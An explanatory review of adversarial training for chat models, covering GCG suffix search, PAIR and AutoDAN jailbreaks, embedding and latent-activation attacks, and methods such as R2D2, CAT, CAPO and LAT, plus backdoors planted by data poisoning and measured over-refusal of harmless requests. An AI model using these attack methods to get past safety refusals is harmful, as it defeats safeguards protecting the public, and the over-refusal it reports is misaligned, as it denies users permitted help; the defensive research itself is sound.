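# Cheaper substitutes for worst-case attacks in the adversarial training of language models

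## Why adversarial training of language models is expensive

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks resist attacks. An algorithm alters the network's inputs or internal states to make it fail, and training then adjusts the network to behave well despite them. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, where pixel changes too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the aim is instead that a model that refuses harmful requests keeps refusing when someone tries to trick it.

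Developers fine-tune chat models to refuse some requests, but people keep finding ways around the refusal. These attacks, called "jailbreaks", include stories written by people, rewordings by a second language model, and strings of near-gibberish found by a search program. Training a model against the strongest attacks takes a lot of compute because the search has to be repeated as the model changes, and one search can take hundreds of thousands of runs of the model. Several research groups have therefore proposed substitutes that need less compute, which perturb the numbers inside the model or cut the search short.

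### The min-max problem

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write adversarial training in its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\;\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y is the output the trainer wants for it, and 𝒟 is the dataset of such pairs. The network is f, and θ is its weights, which training adjusts. The perturbation δ is a change to the input, and T(x) is the set of changes the trainer allows. The loss ℒ grows as the network's output gets further from y.

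The inner step of adversarial training is the "max" in the formula, which finds the worst-case perturbation, the alteration in T(x) that gives the highest loss. The symbol 𝔼 averages this loss over the dataset, and the "min" finds the weights that make the average as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between maximizing and minimizing. A search looks for a damaging δ at the current weights, and an update then changes the weights to lower the loss at that δ. Because the weights have changed, the search has to start over.

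Solving the inner step exactly is NP-hard even for image networks, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, so every version of adversarial training approximates it.

The set T(x) also means something different for chatbots than for images. In image work, it is deliberately small. Each pixel may change by at most some ε, so that the picture still looks the same. Someone attacking a chatbot can type anything. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) conclude that adversarial training against text attacks therefore restricts what the model may output, whereas in image work it smooths the model's response to small changes. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) suggest limiting the attacker's computing budget, measured in runs of the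 model, since the only other limit is the model's maximum input length.

### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector (a long list of numbers) that represents it. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to each token's vector. The vector carried from layer to layer is called the residual stream. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for each possible next token. It produces a reply by choosing a token, appending it to the text and repeating the process. The intermediate numbers are called activations.

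*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as two functions in sequence, one that turns text into activations and one that turns activations into output probabilities. A perturbation can change either the text that enters the first function or the activations that pass from the first to the second.

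Forward and backward passes account for nearly all the compute. A forward pass runs the model once from input to output and computes the loss. A backward pass works through the same computation in reverse to compute the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight or each number in the input.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the gradient to approximate the worst case. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set it out for images as a short loop. The perturbation δ starts at zero or at a random value, and the loop then repeats two operations N times:

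$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big),\qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(\delta,\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon)$$

Each step first moves every pixel by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. It then applies a projection, which pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Each step needs its own gradient, so training with N steps takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training. For images, N can be small. According to Jain and colleagues, one to five gradient computations are enough for an attack, and even strong training schemes use fewer than ten steps.

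### From pixels to tokens

PGD suits images because a slightly changed pixel is still a valid pixel. With text, the gradient at a token's embedding gives a direction in which to move, but the resulting vector generally doesn't match any token in the vocabulary, and an attacker typing a prompt can only send tokens.

The attack has to search an enormous space of whole-token combinations. If it appends a 20-token suffix to a harmful request and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes. Even a two-token suffix has about a billion possibilities. Changing just one token in an existing 20-token suffix offers about 640,000 alternatives, and checking each one exactly takes a forward pass.

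Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, makes the search feasible by using the gradient as a rough guide. Its objective is the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCG}} = -\log f_\theta(t\mid x)$$

where x is the request with its suffix, t is a target string such as the opening of a compliant answer, and f(t | x) is the probability the model gives to t after x. At each step a backward pass estimates which token swaps would make the target more likely. GCG then tests a random batch of the promising swaps with real forward passes, and the best one becomes the starting point for the next step. The testing is necessary because swapping a token is a jump, and a gradient is only reliable for small moves.

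The testing is also why the attack takes so much computation. Jain and colleagues describe the original attack as 500 steps on a 20-token suffix, with 513,000 model evaluations across two models, or 513 per model at each step. They estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision. Training needs thousands of attack strings, and Mazeika and colleagues report that generating just one against a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

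Jain and colleagues tried to avoid searching for attacks. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on data in which one example in five was an attack prompt that people had written during earlier safety testing, paired with a refusal. The suffix attack succeeded on 96% of harmful requests with or without the extra data. It succeeded on 95% when they added the data to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. When they also trained the model away from the harmful answers, it repeated the same token over and over. However, the starting models were poor candidates for this training, since the one without the extra data complied with 95% of harmful requests even when it wasn't attacked. The result is evidence against using a fixed set of old attacks as a remedy, but it doesn't show how the same data would affect a model that already refused well.

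### R2D2

The first method to make real text attacks affordable in training came with HarmBench, a benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues built to compare attacks and defences on equal terms. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text only. Its measure is the attack success rate, the share of an attack's attempts that obtain the harmful behaviour:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

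In this formula, x₁ to x_N are the attack prompts, f_T(x_i) is the model's reply to prompt x_i, cut off after T tokens, and y is now the harmful behaviour that the attacker wants. The judge c is a fine-tuned language model that outputs 1 if the reply shows that behaviour and 0 otherwise. It agreed with human labels in 93% of cases. Earlier work used cruder judges that looked for set phrases. With those judges, the choice of T alone could shift the success rate by up to 30%, so rates from papers with different set-ups are hard to compare reliably.

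The training method is Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. Instead of searching for a new suffix each time, it keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and goes on improving them while the model trains. Each iteration runs as follows:

1. Draw 8 prompts from the pool at random.
2. Improve each with 5 steps of GCG against the model as it now stands.
3. Compute the losses on the improved prompts and update the weights.
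4. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool, so that the suffixes stay varied.

The losses for the attack prompts are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

The away loss is high when the model assigns a high probability to the harmful target t, and it falls to zero as that probability does. The toward loss trains the model to give a fixed refusal instead. A model trained on these two losses alone could keep both low by refusing everything, so R2D2 adds a utility loss, which is ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues keep all three parts but use the plain logarithm of the harmful answer's probability as the away loss. This logarithm can fall without limit, so they reduce its effect on training once it drops below a cutoff. They also tried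 the HarmBench form but found no setting that made a model both robust and useful.

Mazeika and colleagues ran R2D2 for 500 iterations, which took 16 hours on eight A100s. The run used 20,000 GCG steps to produce 4,000 improved prompts, whereas a full 500-step search for each would have needed two million. Each suffix in the original pool and its replacements received about 40 steps on average, less than a tenth of a full attack. So although R2D2 serves as the compute-heavy baseline, its training attacks are already well short of the worst case.

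R2D2 worked well against GCG, the attack it was trained on. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version, the most robust of the other models. R2D2 was also more robust against every attack tested than Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but no adversarial training. The gain was smaller against methods unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies.

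It is less clear whether the model stayed useful. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, against 6.5 for a comparable model, and Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that it had kept its general performance. Xhonneux and colleagues later found that the model refused to tell a story when they phrased the request as a blunt command, the style of the harmful requests it had trained on, but complied when they asked politely. It responded to a dangerous request in the same way. At least some of its apparent robustness was therefore a reaction to how requests were phrased.

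Sheshadri and colleagues use R2D2 as their strong but computationally expensive baseline, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents it as the example of adversarial training associated with HarmBench.

### What a cheaper substitute has to do

A surrogate perturbation takes the place of the searched-for text attack in the inner step. Whether it is good enough breaks down into three questions, which are easy to run together:

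- **Resemblance:** does the surrogate change the model's activations in the way real attacks do? Comparing the activations under both gives the answer.
- **Strength:** is it close to the worst case within its own set of allowed perturbations? A longer and more careful search of the same set will tell.
- **Transfer:** does training on it make the model robust to real attacks? Only attacking the trained model can settle this.

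A surrogate attack can be strong, resemble real attacks, or train protection that transfers to them, but having one of these properties does not guarantee the others. PGD on embeddings may come very close to the worst perturbation of a given size and still produce vectors that no typed text could produce. A perturbation that copies the usual internal effect of a jailbreak resembles real attacks, but it represents a typical attack, and the min-max problem asks for the worst one. R2D2 trains on real token suffixes, so their resemblance to GCG attacks is hardly in question, yet its protection was still weaker against PAIR. A surrogate could also be weak or unrealistic and still change the weights in a useful way, so researchers have to measure transfer before they can claim it.

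### The precedent from image models

Work on images had already shown how adversarial training can go wrong when the inner step uses little compute. The version that uses the least compute is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in 2014, which replaces the PGD loop with a single full-size step. For years researchers thought it too weak to train against. In 2020 Wong and colleagues revived it with one change, starting from a random point inside the allowed range instead of from zero. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. Each pixel could change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

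| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD, same accelerations | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

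The best one-step model came within five points of the PGD-trained model and took less than a fifth of the time to train. In a separate test, one-step training took about 6 minutes to reach 45% accuracy under attack, and seven-step PGD took about 17. The original PGD code had taken more than three days, so most of the speed-up from days to minutes came from faster training techniques that helped both methods.

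The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. After training goes well for a while, the network's accuracy under PGD falls to zero within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the data), even on the images it trained on, while it resists the one-step attack better than ever. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this in one run at around epoch 23, when accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone who tested that network only with the attack used in training would have concluded that it had become much more robust.

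In the language of the previous section, the surrogate lost its strength partway through training. Before the collapse, the loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than the loss under one step, so the single step was nearly the worst case. One step finds the worst case only if the loss is close to linear across the allowed range. The network could therefore escape the one-step attack by becoming sharply non-linear there, and it did. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked this by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The alignment between the two, where 1 means the same direction, dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

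Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by giving the network more varied perturbations to learn from. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to the corners of the allowed range, which removed the variety, and the trained network was as robust as before (50.6% against 50.5%). They argued that a random start only makes the perturbation smaller on average, and a single step of reduced size did equally well. The random start raised the largest pixel change at which one-step training still worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero again. Two-step PGD also collapsed at larger perturbation sizes.

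Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse by adding a penalty that keeps neighbouring gradients aligned, but this made training about three times slower than plain one-step training. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* that adding random noise to the image itself also prevented it, with no extra computation. As a simple safeguard, Wong and colleagues had meanwhile suggested running a five-step PGD attack on one small batch of training images at the end of each epoch, and stopping training if accuracy suddenly drops.

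There is less evidence on single steps for language models. Xhonneux and colleagues, who normally take ten PGD steps on the token embeddings, also tried a single step as large as the size limit allowed. Robustness improved by a comparable amount, but the trade-off with usefulness was slightly worse.

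## Perturbing token embeddings instead of searching for text

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues proposed in May 2024, runs PGD on a prompt's embeddings instead of searching for text. The resulting vectors generally match no token, so an attacker couldn't type them, but the model can still train on them because its first layer can process any vector.

Training on perturbed embeddings is older than today's chatbots. Two methods from 2020, SMART and FreeLB, used it on encoder models such as BERT, which analyse text instead of writing it. This was meant to make the models' outputs less sensitive to small changes in the input.

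### Embedding attacks as a threat

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) showed that a chat model is easy to attack by changing its token embeddings. The attack adjusts the embeddings of many tokens at once, with no limit on the size of the change, to make the model more likely to begin its response by complying. Llama 2 7B Chat did so for every request in the test set, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes, whereas a single step of GCG takes more than 500.

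An attacker can't type perturbed embeddings into a chat window, and the embeddings don't transfer to other models because each model has its own embedding space. The attack therefore threatens only models with public weights, which an attacker can run on their own computer. Schwinn and colleagues question whether anyone can protect such models against it. For a company that hosts its chatbot and accepts only text, the attack is useful mostly as a fast way to generate training examples.

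### How CAT works

CAT trains on harmful requests from HarmBench. Each request x comes with a refusal y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that", and a harmful answer ŷ. For each request, training does the following:

1. Look up the embeddings of the prompt's n tokens, each a vector of k numbers.
2. Add a perturbation vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token i.
3. Take ten gradient steps that change these vectors so that the harmful answer becomes more likely, while keeping each one within a size limit.
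4. Update the weights so that, at the perturbed embeddings, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.

The set of allowed perturbations is

$$T_{\text{cont}}(x)=\big\{\delta\in\mathbb{R}^{n\times k}\;:\;\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every token } i\big\}$$

and each gradient step is

$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

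Here x + δ means the prompt's embeddings with the perturbations added, and ‖δᵢ‖₂ is the ordinary length of the vector δᵢ. If a step makes a vector longer than ε, a projection shortens it to length ε. The limit applies to each token separately, so an attack can change a long prompt more in total than a short one.

Xhonneux and colleagues set ε, the limit on how far each embedding could move, as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. They used 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. The limit for their two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini, is uncertain, because the main text gives 0.1 for both but the table of training settings lists 0.3 for the CAT runs.

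CAT's inner step differs slightly from the standard min-max problem. The standard attack would look for the perturbation that makes the refusal least likely, whereas CAT's attack makes one particular harmful answer more likely. CAT then uses the same perturbation to train the model both to refuse and to avoid the harmful answer. Xhonneux and colleagues considered computing a separate attack for each goal but left it for later work, partly because of the extra computation.

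The training loss has the same three parts as in R2D2:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}=\tfrac12\,g_{0.5}\big(-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big)+\tfrac12\,g_{-5}\big(\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big)-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

In order, these are the toward, away and utility losses, where xᵤ and yᵤ are the prompt and reply of a harmless conversation. The function g applies a cut-off c:

$$g_c(\mathcal{L})=\begin{cases}\mathcal{L} & \text{if }\mathcal{L}\ge c\\ 0.999\,c+0.001\,\mathcal{L} & \text{if }\mathcal{L}<c\end{cases}$$

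Below the cut-off, the gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its size, so training almost stops pushing on that term. In terms of probability, this happens when the harmful answer falls below about 0.7% or the refusal rises above about 61%. (The paper's main text prints the inequality the other way round, which would switch the loss off while the model is still failing. Its appendix describes the version given here.)

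Xhonneux and colleagues added the cut-offs after early runs in which the away loss dominated training. When training pushed that loss very far, the models generally stopped answering harmless requests. The researchers also used about seven harmless conversations for every harmful request.

### CAPO, the version without harmless data

The harmless conversations have a drawback, which is that fine-tuning on them may change how the model handles unrelated tasks. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore developed a second method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO). It creates the perturbations in the same way as CAT but replaces the three-part loss with one borrowed from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Here the better answer is the refusal and the worse one is the harmful answer:

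$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The reference model, with weights θ₀, is a frozen copy of the model from before training. h measures how much more strongly the trained model favours the refusal under attack than the reference model does without an attack.

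Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, uses a loss that keeps falling as h grows. CAPO uses the squared loss of a variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which is lowest when h equals 1/(2β). For Gemma, β was 0.25, so the target was 2. If h goes above 2, the loss rises again and training pulls the model back. (The paper puts a minus sign in front of this loss. The sign suits DPO's formula, but with a square it would drive h away from the target.)

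The reference model is given the prompt without the perturbation. This matters because the perturbation can also mislead the original model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model favours the refusal by 5 on the logarithmic scale when given the plain request, but favours the harmful answer by 5 when given the perturbed one. With a target of 2 and the plain request as the reference, the trained model has to favour the refusal by 7 under attack. If the reference model were also given the perturbation, the trained model would only have to improve from −5 to −3, which would leave the harmful answer about 20 times more likely than the refusal.

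Xhonneux and colleagues made this choice because training was unstable in their DPO experiments when the reference model saw the attack. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) later derived the same rule for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system reads. They start from an ideal model that ignores the attack and otherwise responds as the original model would. Its output on the attacked input must then equal the original model's output on the clean input, which anyone can compute. In their experiments with text attacks and a DPO-type loss, showing the reference model the clean input reduced the success rate of one search-based attack on Llama 3.1 8B from 29.2% to 12.3%.

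The argument is weaker for jailbreaks, because a harmful request is still harmful without the perturbation, whereas removing an injected instruction leaves a harmless task. The original model's response is therefore a good standard only if that model refuses the plain request. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, found that Mistral-7B complied with 80% of plain harmful requests before they trained it with CAPO and 67.5% afterward. Llama 2 7B Chat's compliance rate, only 2.5% before training, fell to zero.

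According to Xhonneux and colleagues, CAPO needs no harmless data because its loss implicitly keeps the trained model close to the original, which prevents it from refusing everything. The finite target for h supports this, since the loss does not reward making refusals ever more likely. However, the loss only compares the two models on harmful requests, so it does not directly measure how the trained model responds to harmless ones. The test results suggest that this sometimes matters.

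### What the perturbations include and leave out

Most of the perturbed prompts in CAT's training set could never occur in a chat, because their vectors match no tokens.

CAT also leaves out most of what real attackers do. It keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it never adds a suffix as GCG does. It also keeps every perturbed embedding close to the original, so it never rewrites the request or places it inside a story. Zhang and colleagues describe a later method, MixAT, that adds text attacks to the embedding perturbations.

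The two sets of attacks may therefore share almost nothing except the unaltered prompt, so only tests can show whether protection carries over. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simplified model to give a theoretical explanation of why it might.

Perturbing embeddings doesn't always work. Chen and colleagues tried it in their adversarial training against prompt injection. It was faster than searching for text, but they didn't find it effective.

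### Results against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT on five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They attacked each with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. Because these attacks take a lot of compute, they used only the first 40 requests in the HarmBench test set.

They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They also wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake", in the same commanding style as the harmful ones, and counted how many the model answered. The first three columns of numbers below are attack success rates.

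| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% |
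| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 20% | 0% | 7.5% | 54.1% | 5.3 | 64% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 56.7% | 5.51 | 97.5% |
| Zephyr, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% |

The paper is inconsistent about some of these numbers. The chart in the published version shows no successful attacks on Zephyr after CAT, and the text gives 40% instead of 60% for PAIR against R2D2.

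CAT made the models much more resistant to GCG, although it never trained them on suffixes. GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 5% on Gemma and from 42.5% to 5% on Llama 2. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that continuous training needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

PAIR was harder to stop. CAT made no difference to its success rate on Phi-3-mini and reduced it only slightly on Mistral. A possible reason is that PAIR rewrites the whole request, which the perturbations don't imitate, but that doesn't explain why CAT worked so well against PAIR on Zephyr. CAPO did better against PAIR on both Phi-3-mini and Mistral. Phi-3-mini still answered 90% of the harmless requests after CAPO, so it showed little over-refusal. Mistral answered only 64% of them and Zephyr 72.5%, so some of the protection on those two models may come from a greater tendency to refuse commands.

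The knowledge scores changed little after CAT, but conversational ability declined more. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.75 to 1.8 points for the models in the table. CAT also reduced Gemma's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 71.4% to 60.5%.

Two further experiments support the claim that the perturbations themselves cause the gains. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but no perturbation, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, or one request out of 40. They also trained Gemma with different values of ε and compared each model's loss under the embedding attack with its loss under GCG. The two losses were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99, p = 0.0075), but these values imply a sample of just four models, all versions of Gemma.

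The sample of 40 requests is also small. An attack that fails on all of them could still have a true success rate as high as 7% on similar requests, using a 95% upper bound. Results may also vary between training runs. When Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral with CAPO from the public code, GCG succeeded on 55% of requests, compared with 20% in the original paper.

### The missing chat template

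The last column of the table shows a problem that earlier tests missed. Before a chatbot receives a user's message, the software puts it into a chat template, a fixed format with markers that show where the message ends and the reply should begin. Chat models learn to refuse in this format.

Researchers had been using the chat template to test safety but not to test usefulness, because the standard versions of MMLU and ARC don't include it. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that this tests the model in two different modes. A model could refuse nearly everything in chat and still score well on a knowledge test, but a real chatbot doesn't turn its template on or off depending on the question. ARC is especially uninformative here because it only compares the probabilities of the possible answers, so the model can't refuse.

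R2D2 is the clearest case. Its MMLU score was higher than the original Zephyr's, but with the template on, it answered only 17 of the 40 harmless requests. MT-Bench uses the template but still didn't reveal the problem. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to R2D2's sensitivity to blunt phrasing.

They then gave the models 5,700 MMLU questions with the template on. The original models they tested refused none. R2D2 refused 308 and Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, so the two were much closer than on the 40 harmless requests. The other models refused at most 20 questions after CAT and at most 2 after CAPO.

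Polite phrasing could also weaken the protection. Xhonneux and colleagues reworded the harmful requests as polite questions, without any other attack, and R2D2 complied with 12.5% of them. Mistral's compliance rate fell from 42.5% to 15% after CAT, and Zephyr's fell from 52.5% to zero, but Gemma's rose from 5% to 10% after CAPO. The true rates may be higher, because the automatic judge marked several harmful answers as safe.

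## Optimising perturbations of hidden activations

CAT perturbs a prompt's embeddings, while latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations that pass between layers. In both methods, PGD finds the perturbation and training updates the weights to resist it. The argument for LAT is that a perturbation deeper in the model is a better substitute for a real attack.

### Where the perturbation goes

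LAT relies on the division of the model into two functions, which meet at some layer:

$$f_\theta(x)=r_\theta\big(a_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here a computes the activations and r takes them as input. LAT adds a perturbation δ to the activations, so r receives a(x) + δ. If the model is split right after the embeddings, this is the kind of perturbation CAT uses.

The inner step comes in two versions:

$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;-\log r_\theta\big(y\mid a_\theta(x)+\delta\big)$$

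$$\text{targeted:}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;-\log r_\theta\big(\hat y\mid a_\theta(x)+\delta\big)$$

As before, y is the reply the trainer wants, such as a refusal, and ŷ is a particular harmful answer. The untargeted attack makes y as unlikely as possible, so any other output will do, including gibberish. The targeted attack makes ŷ as likely as possible, so the trainer has to supply an example of the bad behaviour in advance. In both versions, the weight update then makes y more likely with the perturbation still in place.

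### From image classifiers to language models

Kumari, Singh and colleagues developed a form of LAT for image classifiers in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019). They attacked the inner layers of networks that adversarial training had already made fairly robust. They limited the size of the perturbation at each layer based on how far ordinary attacks on the image moved that layer's activations. Within those limits, the inner layers were easier to attack than the image itself.

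Their reason for training the inner layers uses the Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. For a network in two parts,

$$L_f\le L_r\cdot L_a$$

so making either part less sensitive lowers the bound for the whole network. The reverse doesn't hold, since a network can be robust overall while one of its parts is fragile.

Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on a weighted mix of two losses, one with the image perturbed and one with an inner layer perturbed. After two epochs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 53.8%, compared with 47.1% after the same amount of further ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images was also half a point higher. Random noise at the inner layer gave only 47.0%, so the gain depended on optimising the perturbation. Gains on three other datasets were four to six points,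 though clean accuracy fell by two points on one of them. The figures are for the best layer, which varied between datasets.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (March 2024) applied untargeted LAT to language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They wanted to protect against failures that developers hadn't found. They perturbed activations only as a training tool, not because they were worried about an attacker who could change them.

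Their main test case was the trojan, or backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a preset response when a certain trigger appears. They planted trojans by poisoning the training data, then fine-tuned on clean data that never contained the triggers. During fine-tuning, they perturbed either the input (the embeddings, for text) or an inner layer. As a control, they also tried random perturbations of the inner layer.

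The benefit varied widely between tasks. On image classification, LAT gave the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness to 18 kinds of attack absent from training. Casper and colleagues measured this as the area under the curve of best trade-offs, which improved by 68% more with LAT than with input perturbations. For a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage was only about 1%.

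For text generation, Casper and colleagues planted the same eight trojans in Llama 2 7B Chat in two experiments with different fine-tuning data. LAT removed the trojans better than embedding perturbations in one experiment and worse in the other. In some runs, fine-tuning with any of the three kinds of perturbation strengthened the trojans. The comparison also favoured LAT, because the researchers could try several layers and keep one that scored well, while input perturbations offer no such choice. They didn't test jailbreaks.

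### The argument from abstract features

The argument for perturbing deeper layers is that activations represent increasingly abstract features of a prompt as it passes through the model. An early layer might mostly encode which words are present, while a later one might encode that the text is fiction or that the request is dangerous. Many differently worded jailbreaks could work by causing the same few changes in these later features. If so, training against a single shift in the activations that produces those changes could protect the model from all of these jailbreaks, including ones nobody has found.

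A second step in the argument applies at any layer. Take an attack prompt x′ with the same number of tokens as the original request x, and let

$$\delta=a_\theta(x')-a_\theta(x)$$

Adding this δ to the activations of x turns them into the activations of x′, so the model starts its reply exactly as if someone had typed the attack. If δ is within the size limit, the worst-case perturbation damages the start of the reply at least as much as that prompt does. Searching over activations is therefore a relaxation of searching over text, meaning that it covers the text attacks within the limit and many other perturbations too. Casper and colleagues point out that a layer generally can't produce every possible vector, so some perturbed states correspond to no prompt. They see this as an advantage because it lets training cover failures that a search over known inputs would miss.

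However, the relaxation helps only if the limit ε is large enough. A jailbreak that rewrites the whole request may move the activations much further than ε allows. Raising ε covers more of these attacks, but it also includes more activations that no text could produce, and learning to handle those activations may make the model somewhat less useful.

The claim about abstraction is easier to test, and several results could count against it:

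- **Early layers work best.** If abstraction is what helps, the best layers should be well past the embeddings. Casper and colleagues tried a range of layers and settled on the third of 24 in their text classifier and the fourth of 32 in Llama 2. In their image classifier, they perturbed a layer near the end. The results for language models therefore give the argument little support, although a layer slightly past the embeddings did often beat the embeddings themselves.
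- **Random shifts work as well as optimised ones.** The benefit would then come from a general tolerance of noise. Kumari and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both ran this control, and optimised perturbations usually did better.
- **Reworded prompts still succeed.** If a model resists large shifts in its activations but still falls for new wordings, the shifts don't represent those prompts. Attacks such as PAIR test this.

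Sheshadri and colleagues also suggest that LAT may remove the circuitry behind a harmful behaviour, whereas ordinary fine-tuning tends only to suppress it. They say their results support this idea but don't confirm it, and they left the internal mechanism to later work. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines how LAT changes a model's internal representation of refusal. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion to justify applying targeted LAT to statements from a personality questionnaire, with perturbations that push the model to agree with undesirable ones.

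### Choices in targeted LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues introduced their version of targeted LAT in July 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. For the jailbreak experiments, Mistral-7B generated the requests, Zephyr-7B the harmful answers and Llama 2 7B Chat the refusals.

Their attack on the activations combines the two objectives given earlier, with a slightly different formula for pushing away from the refusal:

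$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\log r_\theta\big(\hat y\mid a_\theta(x)+\delta\big)-\log\Big(1-r_\theta\big(y\mid a_\theta(x)+\delta\big)\Big)$$

PGD lowers this loss by making the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The weight update then uses the same formula with y and ŷ swapped, which gives the toward and away losses in their HarmBench form.

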